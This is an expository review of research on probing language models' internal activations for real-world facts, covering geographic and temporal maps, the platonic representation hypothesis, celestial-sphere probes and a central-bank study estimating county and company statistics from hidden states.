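# Do language models encode real-world relations beyond what their text describes?

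## What the question means and how internal states are read

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. They compute long lists of numbers as they process a prompt. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have fitted simple statistical models to such numbers to find out what information they contain. When the prompt is the name of a city, a firm or a historical figure, researchers can often recover facts that the prompt does not contain. They disagree about what this shows. The network may have built something like a map of the world that its training text describes, it may only have absorbed which words tend to appear near each other, or it may be reproducing published figures that were in its training data.

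In *Revealing economic facts*, a Bank of England working paper, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) gave Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 8B prompts containing only a county's name and a year, such as "Orange County, California in 2019". At the 25th of its 32 layers, the model represents the last token of the prompt as 4,096 numbers. They collected these numbers for 3,142 US counties and fitted a linear regression to estimate county statistics from them, including the unemployment rate and the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue. To test the regression on Orange County, they fitted it only on counties outside California. The estimates improved when the prompt also named the statistic, but the numbers from the name and year alone were still informative. Adding a condensed version of them to standard methods for filling gaps in county data cut the average error by 14%.

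### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and most names take several. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) ran tens of thousands of place and person names through Pythia, a family of research models. It found that 97% of the names spanned more than one token, with a median of three.

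The model looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token, then passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list, and further arithmetic transforms the result. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token attends to the entire prompt. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) therefore takes its readings at the last token, as does most other work in this field.

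The layers do real work on a name. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, compared mentions of "Georgia" the country with mentions of "Georgia" the US state. At the entrance to Llama-2 7B the two sets of mentions lie mixed together; by layer 8 they have separated. (The researchers fed each sentence in twice, so that the second mention could draw on words that come after the name. A bare "Georgia" offers no such help.)

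Training adjusts the network's weights only to give high probability to the token that actually comes next. It does this by lowering the sum of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ over the training text, where $x_t$ is a token and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. Coordinates are never a separate training target. But almost anything might follow a name, and Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) point out in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* that training therefore favors encoding, at the name itself, information that would help with any question that could come next. Consistent with this, they found that explicitly asking for a place's latitude and longitude made little or no difference to how well they could read its position from the hidden state.

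### Fitting a probe

The readout goes by the name of a probe. The researcher collects entities with known values; Gurnee and Tegmark's largest set has 39,585 places with their latitudes and longitudes. Each name goes through the model, and the researcher saves the last token's hidden state at one layer. Stacked up, these states form a matrix $A$ with one row per entity and one column per number in the hidden state. A second matrix $Y$ holds the true values. Ridge regression then looks for the weights $W$ that best turn the one into the other:

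$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W}\; \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 = (A^{\top}A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^{\top}Y$$

The term $\|Y - AW\|_2^2$ adds up the squared errors, and $\lambda\|W\|_2^2$ penalizes large weights. Without this penalty, a regression on 3,142 counties with 4,096 numbers for each could fit any set of training values exactly, even random ones. Researchers choose $\lambda$ by testing candidates on parts of the training set. They then fix the weights, compute $\hat{Y} = A_{\text{test}}\hat{W}$ for names not used in the fitting, and compare the result with the true values.

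Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful enough one could work out the answer itself from partial information, and its success would then reveal little about the model. In practice, a linear probe does almost as well as a more complex one. When Gurnee and Tegmark replaced their linear probe with a small neural network, the share of variance explained for places around the world rose from 0.911 to 0.926 in the largest Llama-2 model.

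However, even a linear probe can add geographic information that the model doesn't encode. Suppose a hidden state encodes only which country a place is in, not its position. From the labelled examples, the probe can learn to assign France a latitude of about 46 degrees and Kenya about zero, and it will then put every French village in the middle of France. The resulting map looks plausible, but the model has supplied only the countries, and the geography has come from the labels. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this problem with their own method. One remedy is to hold out whole countries (or whole states, as with the counties) instead of random names, so that the probe never learns which coordinates go with the held-out country or state. They also warn that a successful probe shows that a linear readout can extract the information, but not whether the model uses it.

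### How to score a readout

The usual score is $R^2$, the share of a quantity's variance that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is a true value, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the mean. A perfect readout scores 1, always guessing the mean scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative. The score depends heavily on how widely the test items are spread. Take five invented places on the equator:

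| Place | True longitude | Predicted longitude | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −120° | −105° | 15° |
| B | −60° | −75° | 15° |
| C | 0° | 15° | 15° |
| D | 60° | 50° | 10° |
| E | 120° | 130° | 10° |

The squared errors sum to 875 and the squared distances from the mean to 36,000, so $R^2 = 1 - 875/36{,}000 \approx 0.98$. Yet the median error is 15 degrees, which on the equator is about 1,670 kilometres, farther than from London to Rome. If the five places were instead at −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 degrees, and the probe missed each by the same amount as before, $R^2$ would drop to about −21, because the positions would vary much less while the errors stayed the same size.

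Rank correlation, usually Spearman's version, measures only whether the predictions come in the right order. It is a perfect 1 for the places in the table and 0.3 once they stand close together. Buckmann and colleagues rely on it because the answers that language models write out include some extreme numbers, which would dominate a score based on squares. But rank correlation ignores scale, so it would still be 1 if every estimate were ten times too high.

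In real results too, a probe can explain most of the variance and still miss by hundreds of kilometres. In Barenholtz's tests, a probe on Llama-2 7B reached an $R^2$ of about 0.9 for the coordinates of places, with a median error of 758 kilometres. A probe on Pythia-2.8B and one on fixed vectors, learned from Wikipedia without processing the name in context, both scored close to 0.8, but their median errors were 1,192 and 2,448 kilometres. A few predictions on the wrong continent can lower $R^2$ without changing the median, so the two measures can rank probes differently. Gurnee and Tegmark note that distance can also mislead, because an error of 500 kilometres is far more serious on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. For each place, they therefore also count how many other places the probe puts closer to that place's true location than it puts the place itself.

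### What "beyond the text" can mean

In the least demanding sense, a fact goes beyond the text if it is absent from the prompt. Every probe in the cases above meets this standard, but so would a model that had memorised a statistical yearbook.

A model can also hold a fact that is missing from its answer. *Inside-Out* (2025) calls this "hidden knowledge" and counts a model as having it if some function of the model's internal states ranks candidate answers more accurately than any function of its outputs. Across three models, the internal scoring was more accurate, by a relative gap of 40% on average. Work on AI safety more often uses the term "latent knowledge" for information that a model holds but does not report in its text output.

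A fact is stated in the training data if some document gives it outright, and implied if no document does but many documents together fix it or make it likely. For example, enough road distances between towns will fix the towns' relative positions, even if no text gives a coordinate. Reports of a plant closure, falling house prices and a bad year for the region do not fix a county's unpublished rate of overdue mortgages, but they make a high rate likely. Buckmann and colleagues have cases like this second one in mind when they suggest that a model may hold a generalised understanding of US counties that could inform an estimate. Their data cannot isolate such cases, because they deliberately chose public statistics from before the models' knowledge cutoffs (the dates after which the training data contains nothing) so that they could check for exact recall.

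Finally, a fact might be absent from training in the sense that nothing in the training data bears on it. If probes recovered facts of that sort, the result would contradict a theorem.

### Why a model cannot add information

The theorem is the data-processing inequality. Write $F$ for the fact, $D$ for everything the model trained on, $S$ for the hidden state and $G$ for the guess that the probe reads off. The mutual information $I(F;D)$ measures how far knowing $D$ reduces one's uncertainty about $F$. If the fact can influence the hidden state only through the training data, and the guess only through the hidden state, then

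$$I(F;G) \le I(F;S) \le I(F;D)$$

Each step can lose information about $F$, but none can add any. If the training data is statistically independent of the fact, $I(F;D)$ is zero, so the guess is also independent of the fact and is right only as often as chance would allow. This happens, for example, when the fact is the result of a coin that someone tosses in private after training ends. The result of next year's election is different because past results and opinion polls carry information about it, so a forecast based on them is a guess at an implied fact.

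Cheng and Cotterell apply the same reasoning to single utterances. In one experiment they used records of a game in which a speaker looks at three colour chips and describes one of them to a partner. The models received only the description, such as "Darkish red". From the ambiguity of the descriptions, Cheng and Cotterell calculated that no readout could come within a set distance of the true colour more than 70% of the time. Probes on six models all stayed below that ceiling, which would hold even for a perfect learner with unlimited text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) uses the same argument against applying language models to numerical records, because a model that has access to a record only through descriptions cannot recover what they left out, however large it is.

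A probing experiment adds two sources of information to the simple chain. The prompt can contain relevant information, since "Orange County, California" names a state. The probe also learns from the true values of other entities, as in the example of the French villages. It can therefore recover at most what the training data, prompt and labels together contain about the fact, and a high score alone does not show how much came from the model. For this reason, researchers run the same probe on simpler inputs to get a baseline.

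*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that the inequality also applies inside the model, so a written answer cannot contain more information about a fact than the internal state that produced it. It is therefore unsurprising that some knowledge is lost between the internal state and the answer, and the interesting question is how much. A linear probe at one layer extracts only part of what the whole internal state holds, so it can also do worse than the written answer, as it did for county populations.

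Computation can still be useful under this inequality, which measures information as it would appear to an observer with unlimited computing power. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that for any real observer, processing can bring out structure that was previously out of reach. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play in board games using only the rules and practice against itself. In one sense the rules already contained everything it learned, but nobody could have learned it just by reading them. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, likewise treat the inequality as an upper limit, within which different procedures can make different parts of the available information accessible. A training corpus may contain thousands of scattered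 hints that together determine a county's mortgage arrears, but that no human reader would ever combine. Whether training combines them is an open empirical question, and the serious dispute is about implied facts of this kind.

### Three explanations and what they predict

Gurnee and Tegmark favour the view that models represent the world. On this view, a network that learns to predict text about places and people comes to arrange them internally much as they are related in reality. If so, a probe should recover implied facts from the hidden states as well as stated ones. It should identify a town's country and also order towns correctly within that country, and it should keep some of its accuracy in regions where it had no labels. Altering the relevant part of the hidden state should change what the model writes.

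Barenholtz holds that word statistics may be enough. Texts about neighbouring places share a vocabulary of language, culture and weather, so a network that tracks which words occur together will give neighbours similar hidden states without having anything like a map. If so, static word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector, should reproduce much of the language model's success, and the model should outperform them mainly at sorting items into the right country or century. Some implied facts would also be recoverable, wherever vocabulary correlates with them.

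The remaining explanation is recall, meaning that the figure appeared in the training data and the probe retrieves a stored copy. If so, the probe should be accurate for numbers that appear in many documents and inaccurate for obscure ones, no matter how many hints surround them. For outcomes after the knowledge cutoff, it should be no more accurate than simple inputs allow.

A single model could do all three at once, storing the population of Orange County, locating the county from the words that appear near its name, and holding a rough map of California. Under any of these explanations, we would expect a high $R^2$ on published facts about familiar places.

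## The case that models represent the world: places, dates and stars

The argument for this view starts from the fact that coordinates are more compact than a list of relations between places. A model that predicts text about 39,585 places could in principle learn separately, for each of about 783 million pairs, which place lies farther north, whether the two share a climate, and how long the drive between them takes. But most of these relations follow at least roughly from the places' latitudes and longitudes, which are only 79,170 numbers. Gurnee and Tegmark state the hypothesis that a network, in compressing its training data, learns "more compact, coherent, and interpretable models of the generative process" behind the text, which includes geography when the text is about places.

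Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested this in a setting where the right answer is known. Park took the coordinates of 5,075 cities, replaced the names with arbitrary codes such as c_0865, and trained transformers (the type of network behind language models) only on the answers to geometric questions, such as the distance between two codes. The coordinates never appeared in the training data, but a linear probe could still recover them from most of the models. In a model trained only on questions about angles, the hidden states of nearby cities first clustered, then spread out into a map as the answers improved. In a model trained on all seven kinds of question, the principal components (the directions in which the hidden states varied most) showed a recognizable map of the world. Finding this map didn't require a probe, because principal components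 can be computed without labels.

Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and trained the seven-question model on them with one kind of question at a time. If every answer came from a single map, enough distances would fix a new city's position, and the model could then answer questions about its angles too. Training on angles did carry over to every other kind of question, but training on distances carried over to none. So a model can contain a readable map and still fail to put new places on it in a way that lets it answer every kind of question about them. Park's training data also favored the hypothesis unusually strongly, because every line was an exact function of the coordinates, whereas most English sentences about Lyon are about something other than its location.

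### The platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) extend the argument from single models to neural networks in general. They propose that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better able to find the best solution, and networks tend toward simple solutions. Park's experiment supports the point about tasks. Among models that had no kind of question in common, those that had each learned two or three kinds had more similar internal geometry than those that had learned only one.

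Huh and colleagues measured convergence in real models using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, they listed the ten pictures that a vision model places nearest to the picture and the ten captions that a language model places nearest to the caption. The score is the average overlap between the two lists. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher, but the highest score was 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbors out of ten, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is a high score.

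"Reality" has a precise and rather thin meaning here. In the mathematical version of the hypothesis, the world is a sequence of events, and a picture or a piece of text is a record of one event. A network learns to tell whether two records come from events close together in time or from unrelated moments. The best such network arranges its vectors so that the dot product of any two equals, up to a constant,

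$$K_{\text{PMI}}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur near each other. The formula measures how much more often they do so than chance would predict. If pictures and words each record every event one-to-one, these probabilities are the same for both, and a vision network and a language network arrive at the same arrangement.

In this derivation, the models converge on a table of which events occur together. The table contains a map only to the extent that events in neighboring towns tend to coincide. Someone who thinks that word statistics explain the probing results could accept every step. In Huh and colleagues' own example, co-occurrence in text and co-occurrence in images both yield roughly the arrangement of colors that people perceive. They also say that the one-to-one assumption fails in practice, since no photograph expresses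 "I believe in the freedom of speech". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes the modest claim that models come to share a statistical model from the claim that they recover the structure of reality, and argues that the case for the hypothesis does not justify the second claim.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) also challenges the measurements, showing that common similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when their contents are unrelated. Larger networks can represent each item with a longer list of numbers, and longer lists match better by chance. Deeper networks also offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each picture had the wrong one, recomputed the score many times, and counted only what exceeded the shuffled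 scores. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, a language model's capability correlated at 0.86 with its overall geometric similarity to vision models (measured by linear CKA), and afterwards at 0.45. For nearest-neighbor overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable language models therefore match vision models more closely on which items are neighbors, but the trend is much weaker for the distances between items, which a map needs.

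Even the agreement about neighbors is coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection searched for neighbors from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the overlap between one vision model's neighbors and one language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, a picture of a car has few other cars to match, so both models find the same ones. In a large one, the vision model can find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained networks with random weights are more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Some of the similarity must therefore come from the shared architecture, although the measure was again CKA, which Gröger and colleagues found easy to inflate.

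The best theoretical support is for a more modest hypothesis. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generated artificial languages from grammars that share their upper rules, which stand for meaning, but differ in their lower rules and vocabulary. The best possible next-word predictor for such text calculates probabilities for hidden symbols high up in the grammar, which never appear in any sentence, and uses these to predict the next word. In transformers trained on these languages, translations are most alike in the middle layers, as this calculation predicts. Even two networks that were each trained on only one of the languages developed similar neighborhoods. These results illustrate the argument from economy, that good prediction requires inferring hidden causes, in a case where the mathematics is tractable.

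However, two languages could have similar neighborhoods without sharing coordinates. Within a single bilingual model, a probe that Doshi and colleagues fitted on one language worked on the other only if the model's training text had included enough sentences that mixed the two.

### Six datasets of places and dates

To look for a literal map in language models, Gurnee and Tegmark assembled three sets of places (the world, the United States and New York City) and three of dates (the years in which historical figures died, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of *New York Times* headlines). They fitted a probe at every layer of three Llama-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and six smaller Pythia models. Accuracy rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then leveled off. The table gives the results at a layer 60% of the way through.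 Its last two columns give misplacement in the largest model. Misplacement is the share of other entities that the probe put closer to an entity's true position than the entity itself, and its chance level is 0.5.

| Dataset | Entities | R², 7B model | R², 70B model | Misplacement, ordinary test | Misplacement, whole block held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 (country) |
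| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 (state) |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 (borough) |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 (century) |
| Songs, films, books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 (decade) |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 (year) |

In the 70-billion-parameter model, nonlinear probes did worse than the linear ones on three of the six datasets.

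The last column tests for the French villages problem, in which a probe turns knowledge of countries into a fake map. When Gurnee and Tegmark held out a whole country, the share of places that wrongly came closer rose from about one in fourteen to one in six, which is substantially worse but still far better than chance. When plotted, the held-out countries mostly lay in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own arrangement of places and that the probe memorizes how to convert it into latitude and longitude. They concede that the model might instead encode membership in a hierarchy of regions that cut across national borders, which would produce much the same result.

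The results for dates held up better, since leaving an entire century of historical figures out of the probe's training data barely changed its performance. If the hidden state contained only a separate marker for each century, the probe would have learned no weight for the missing century's marker and should have done much worse.

New York is the hardest case for this view, because knowing the country or state doesn't help there. The R² of 0.359 does reflect some local information, as any score above zero must within a single city. But with a whole borough held out, misplacement rose to 0.433, not far below chance. Much of the local information may therefore amount to knowing the borough, which some names reveal. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the weak result to the obscurity of the places, many of which are schools, churches and housing projects. They note that the largest model improved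 most on this dataset, and expect that larger ones could form detailed maps of individual cities.

Gurnee and Tegmark also checked whether the model encodes position in the same way for different kinds of thing. For example, a probe fitted without any landmarks could still place landmarks on the world map with only moderately larger errors. Release dates were the main exception. Misplacement in the largest model rose from 0.159 to 0.271 when one type of work, such as books, was left out of the fitting. Putting ten random tokens before a name made the readout clearly worse, and so did writing the name in capitals. They also found individual neurons whose activity tracks an entity's position or date. Nobody had fitted these neurons to coordinates, so the pattern cannot have come from the labels.

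Gurnee and Tegmark made their conclusion more cautious between versions of their paper. In an early version, which Marcus quotes in *muddles about models*, they wrote that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". Marcus had little doubt about the data but objected that a correlation with space or time is not a causal model of anything. In the later version, Gurnee and Tegmark claim only that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model". They conjecture that the network builds a fuller causal model from these ingredients and uses it for prediction, but say that they have not shown this.

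### Larger models and curved shapes

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) found little more geography in the language models of its day than in word2vec, a static word embedding. The largest model it tested had 345 million parameters. Larger models did contain more geography than smaller ones, though, and that trend has held up. In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) ran the world places through about ten families of models, using the prompt "Where is X in the world?" and reading the hidden state at the name. Even tiny models gave a crude but recognizable map, and accuracy rose consistently with size in every family.

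Larger models also have longer hidden states, which give a probe more inputs and could raise its accuracy for that reason alone. To test this, Godey and colleagues doubled the length of the hidden states by repeating them, and accuracy fell slightly. This is a limited test, because a linear probe can make exactly the same predictions from the repeated states as from the originals. Gurnee and Tegmark's comparison of model families is better evidence. The hidden states of Llama-2 7B and Pythia-6.9B are the same length, but probes were far more accurate on the Llama models. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the reason is training data, since Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

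Godey and colleagues found that errors shrank on every continent as models grew, but the relative gaps between countries widened. Errors were somewhat smaller for countries whose names appear more often in the training data, while a place's population made no difference. Any map learned from text would be least accurate where there is least text, so this pattern fits the alternatives as well as it fits the world-representation view.

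An ordinary probe finds only what the researcher thinks to look for, such as latitude or the year. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, lets the data determine what a linear readout can recover. Let $z_i$ be the release date of work $i$ and $x_i$ its hidden state. The method looks for a function $f$ of the date, together with weights $w$ and a constant $b$, that minimize

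$$\sum_i \left( f(z_i) - w^{\top}x_i - b \right)^2$$

while keeping $f$ at mean zero and variance one, with penalties on large weights and on functions that wiggle. It then looks for a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Together these functions trace a curve through the space of hidden states, or a curved sheet if $z$ is a position on the ground. Mathematicians call such shapes manifolds. The usual probe is the special case in which $f(z)$ is just the date.

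Modell applied this to Gurnee and Tegmark's release dates and US places in Llama-2 7B. For dates, the most readable function was very nearly the year itself. For places, it was one that the model encodes more precisely than either latitude or longitude. After a rotation to make them easier to interpret, the functions of date separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, and many of the functions of position each picked out a single US state. (Modell could also shift the year that the model gives for a song by moving its hidden state along the curve.)

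This result is consistent with both views. Gurnee and Tegmark had conjectured that a model represents position with a mesh of reference points at several scales, from continents down to neighborhoods. Features that cover about one state each would fit that conjecture, but they would also fit a model that simply records which state a place is in. The smoothness of the curve does not settle which is right, because the method itself makes the curve smooth.

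Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, use almost no labels. They work with commercial models that return one vector per text, subtract the vectors of a few late texts from those of a few early ones, and rank the other texts along the resulting direction. This puts State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 in meaningful chronological order, so the order cannot come from training on thousands of labels. But a presidential address, unlike a bare place name, is full of names and events that hint at its date.

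### The night sky

Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, extended the test from places on Earth to objects in the sky. Their 188 objects were the 85 brightest stars, all 88 official constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. They inserted each name into 25 unfinished sentences, such as "in star atlases X lies close to", and took the hidden state at the last token, which gave 4,700 hidden states per layer. They tested seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters.

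A sphere is a harder test than a flat map. A flat map needs two directions in the hidden state, and each can be a simple gradient, such as one from west to east. It also has edges. Astronomers give positions as right ascension $\alpha$ and declination $\delta$, the sky's versions of longitude and latitude. Two stars on the celestial equator with right ascensions of 1° and 359° are two degrees apart in the sky, but a flat chart puts them at opposite ends. To place every object near its true neighbors, a model needs a third dimension:

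$$x = \sin\delta, \qquad y = \cos\delta\,\sin\alpha, \qquad z = \cos\delta\,\cos\alpha$$

Star catalogues normally print $\alpha$ and $\delta$. A model that had only absorbed these numbers should arrange the stars as on a flat chart, so a spherical arrangement is hard to explain as copying from catalogue entries.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich kept the top few principal components, usually eight, and fitted a linear regression from these to the three coordinates of the sphere. To test it, they predicted each object's position using a regression fitted on the other 187. In six of the seven models, regressions on the best layers explained 65% to 85% of the variance, with median errors of 12 to 21 degrees. Random guesses would typically be off by 90 degrees. A constellation usually has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so the predictions generally fall in the right part of the sky, though often not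 in the right constellation.

This test holds out single objects, not whole regions. When Betelgeuse is held out, Rigel, the Orion Nebula and Orion itself are still in the fitting set, and a probe that put each star in the middle of its constellation would have errors not much smaller than these. But with eight components the probe has only 27 adjustable numbers. It can project, shift and stretch the model's arrangement, but it cannot position 188 objects one by one, so most of the layout must already be in the hidden states.

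Berdnikov and Liokumovich tested whether the sphere was only a by-product of a flat chart. For every pair of objects, they measured the squared distance between the two hidden states within the eight components, then estimated how much each coordinate of the sphere and of the flat chart contributed to it. Declination is almost the same as the sphere's $x$, so the test cannot separate those two. Right ascension, which jumps from 360° back to 0°, belongs only to the flat chart, and its contribution was zero or negative. They also looked for a three-dimensional map of space, but found no consistent relation between a star's distance from Earth and its distance from the center of the sphere. The models reproduce the sky as people on Earth see and describe it, where two stars that look close together may be hundreds of light years apart.

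The model that failed was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. OpenAI trained it on a special conversation format, but putting the prompts into that format lowered the score further. Yet when asked directly for coordinates, gpt-oss placed more than 70% of the objects within one degree of their true positions, about as well as the other models that reason before answering. A model can evidently give accurate coordinates without a readable sphere, and the models that do have a readable sphere give far more precise coordinates than the sphere would allow. Berdnikov and Liokumovich do not know what the sphere is for.

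The sphere also depends heavily on the prompt. With prompts such as "the temperature of X is", it nearly disappeared from the top eight components and was weak even in the top 32. By contrast, Gurnee and Tegmark could read locations on Earth from the name alone. After "in star atlases X lies close to", the model is about to name a neighbor, and stars close together share many neighbors. The model's hidden states for those stars might then be similar simply because the same words are likely to come next. Berdnikov and Liokumovich list a version of this possibility among their open questions, along with whether co-occurrence in the training text could explain the whole arrangement.

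### If nothing simpler explained the results

If no simpler explanation held up, these results would show that a network can learn how things are arranged in space and time from text describing them, and that it stores the arrangement in a form with its own geometry. In practice, the network could then represent facts that its text only implies, because a map determines the distance and direction between two villages even if no document mentions them together.

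Building its map from word statistics would not count against the view that a network represents the world, because in Huh and colleagues' derivation, networks come to represent the world through co-occurrence. The view would be weaker if the statistics gave only coarse information, such as the country or the century, and the network added little to them. The results for held-out New York boroughs suggest that this is the case, but those for held-out centuries suggest otherwise.

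Marcus objected that even an accurate map would not be a model of how the world works. It would show where a port is, but not what happens to the town if the port closes.

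## The case that models know more than they say: counties and firms

To estimate how many mortgages in a county are overdue, a model would need to know more than the county's location. It would need something like a profile of the place: whether it is rich or poor, growing or shrinking, urban or rural. Buckmann and colleagues argue that language models contain such profiles of counties and companies, and that a probe can often get better estimates from them than the models write when asked. If they are right, models encode a good deal about what places and firms are like, as well as where they are.

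### Two readings of one prompt

The Bank of England study covers the 3,142 US counties, 374 districts in the UK, 401 in Germany, 244 regions of the European Union and 1,986 companies listed in the United States. It uses 46 statistics, from 2019 for the places and from 2022 for the companies. For most tests, Buckmann and colleagues wrote prompts that name the statistic and stop just before its value, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They then took two estimates from Llama 3 8B. One is the text output, which is the number the model writes to complete the sentence. The other comes from a probe at layer 25, as before.

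They dropped impossible answers, such as an unemployment rate above 50%, and scored both methods on the remaining cases, which if anything favors the text output. They also tried asking outright, giving the model five solved examples, and telling it to think carefully, but the unfinished sentence produced the best answers on average, and more of them. When they asked outright for a company's debt-to-equity ratio, the model gave a figure only 79% of the time.

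All the regional tests held out whole states, countries or similar areas, but the companies were not grouped this way. A probe tested on one bank has usually been trained on other banks' figures, so it may do fairly well just by identifying the company as a bank.

### Common and rare statistics

The table gives rank correlations with the true values for some of the 46 statistics.

| Entities | Statistic | Probe | Text output |
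|---|---|---|---|
| US counties | Population | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| US counties | Unemployment rate | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| US counties | Life expectancy | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| US counties | Rent for two bedrooms | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| US counties | Mortgages 90 or more days overdue | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| US counties | Businesses per 100,000 people | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| German districts | Government employees per 1,000 people | 0.63 | 0.11 |
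| German districts | Investment per employee | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| EU regions | Unemployment rate | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| EU regions | Burglaries per 100,000 people | 0.55 | −0.43 |
| US companies | Total assets | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| US companies | Return on assets | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| US companies | Price-to-book ratio | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| US companies | Cost-to-revenue ratio | 0.60 | −0.03 |

The probe ranked the entities better than the text output did on 39 of the 46 statistics, worse on six, and equally well on British house prices. Most of the six are figures that people look up often, such as population and unemployment. For many counties, especially large ones, Llama wrote the exact population. On other statistics its answers bunched on a few values. For example, it gave every German district the same number of hospital beds per 1,000 people. The probe's estimates didn't bunch, but they didn't reproduce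 exact figures either. This suggests that the probe reads something more general than a stored number, though it doesn't rule out recall.

The comparison is uneven because the probe learns from labels and the text output does not. Scoring by rank removes one of the probe's advantages, knowing the right scale. But as in the example of the French villages, the labels can also supply part of the answer. If the hidden state encodes only that a county is poor and rural, the probe can learn from counties in other states that such places have more arrears, and so produce a reasonable estimate that the model did not encode. Llama's ranking of EU regions by burglaries came out partly backwards, and even a few labels could improve such a ranking by showing which direction is correct.

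The probe picks up more than the differences between states. Buckmann and colleagues repeated the comparison within each state that has at least 50 counties, and the probe still beat the text output in most of these states on every statistic they could test except population. They could not test overdue mortgages, because no state had data for 50 counties. So they did not check whether the probe can rank counties within a single state on overdue mortgages, which gave one of the most striking results in the study (0.70 against 0.41).

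The probes' lead over text outputs held in all four models that they compared on counties and companies: Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini with 3.8 billion. Probes improved steadily with model size, and text outputs less regularly. The average gap in rank correlation was widest for the small models and about 0.16 for the two larger ones. They had to read the 70-billion-parameter model's hidden states from a heavily compressed copy, while its text came from the full version, so its true gap may be wider. They leave open whether the gap persists in larger and more accurate models.

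### Other ways of asking

A model that answers one question poorly may still be able to put the information into words if it has time to work the figure out, or if it gets an easier question. Buckmann and colleagues tested whether time helps by comparing Qwen QwQ-32B, a model from early 2025 that reasons at length before answering, with Qwen 2.5 32B, the model it was built from. For overdue mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, QwQ's reasoning included two different national averages, a question about whether Hurricane Sandy still mattered seven years on, and a guess that a county with economic problems would be above the state's average. QwQ used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, against eight for the base model. The reasoning helped substantially on the three county statistics where the base model was weakest, but it brought no consistent gain overall, and a probe on the base model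 was more accurate than either model's answers on most statistics.

Easier questions helped more. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What can LLM tell us about cities?*, set 41 tasks about cities and districts, from methane emissions in China to taxi rides in New York. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for each figure directly, and its answers had a smaller typical error than simply guessing the average in only two tasks. In a dozen, the answers were unusable. A regression on its hidden states did better than the average in 29 tasks. Li and colleagues then had the model name traits that should matter for the figure and score each place on them from 0 to 10, and fitted a regression to these scores instead. This beat the average in 31 tasks. (For every task they report the best of several regression methods, and cities from one country can appear in both the fitting and the test sets, so both counts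 are somewhat generous.)

One of their examples shows why this works. A language model has no access to hourly taxi counts for New York's Garment District or for Arden Heights on Staten Island, but it can describe the Garment District as mainly commercial and Arden Heights as mainly residential. From these descriptions, a regression can learn that taxis drop people off in the Garment District in the morning and pick them up in the evening. Much of what a probe reads from a county's hidden state may also be traits that the model could put into words, but only in reply to a different question.

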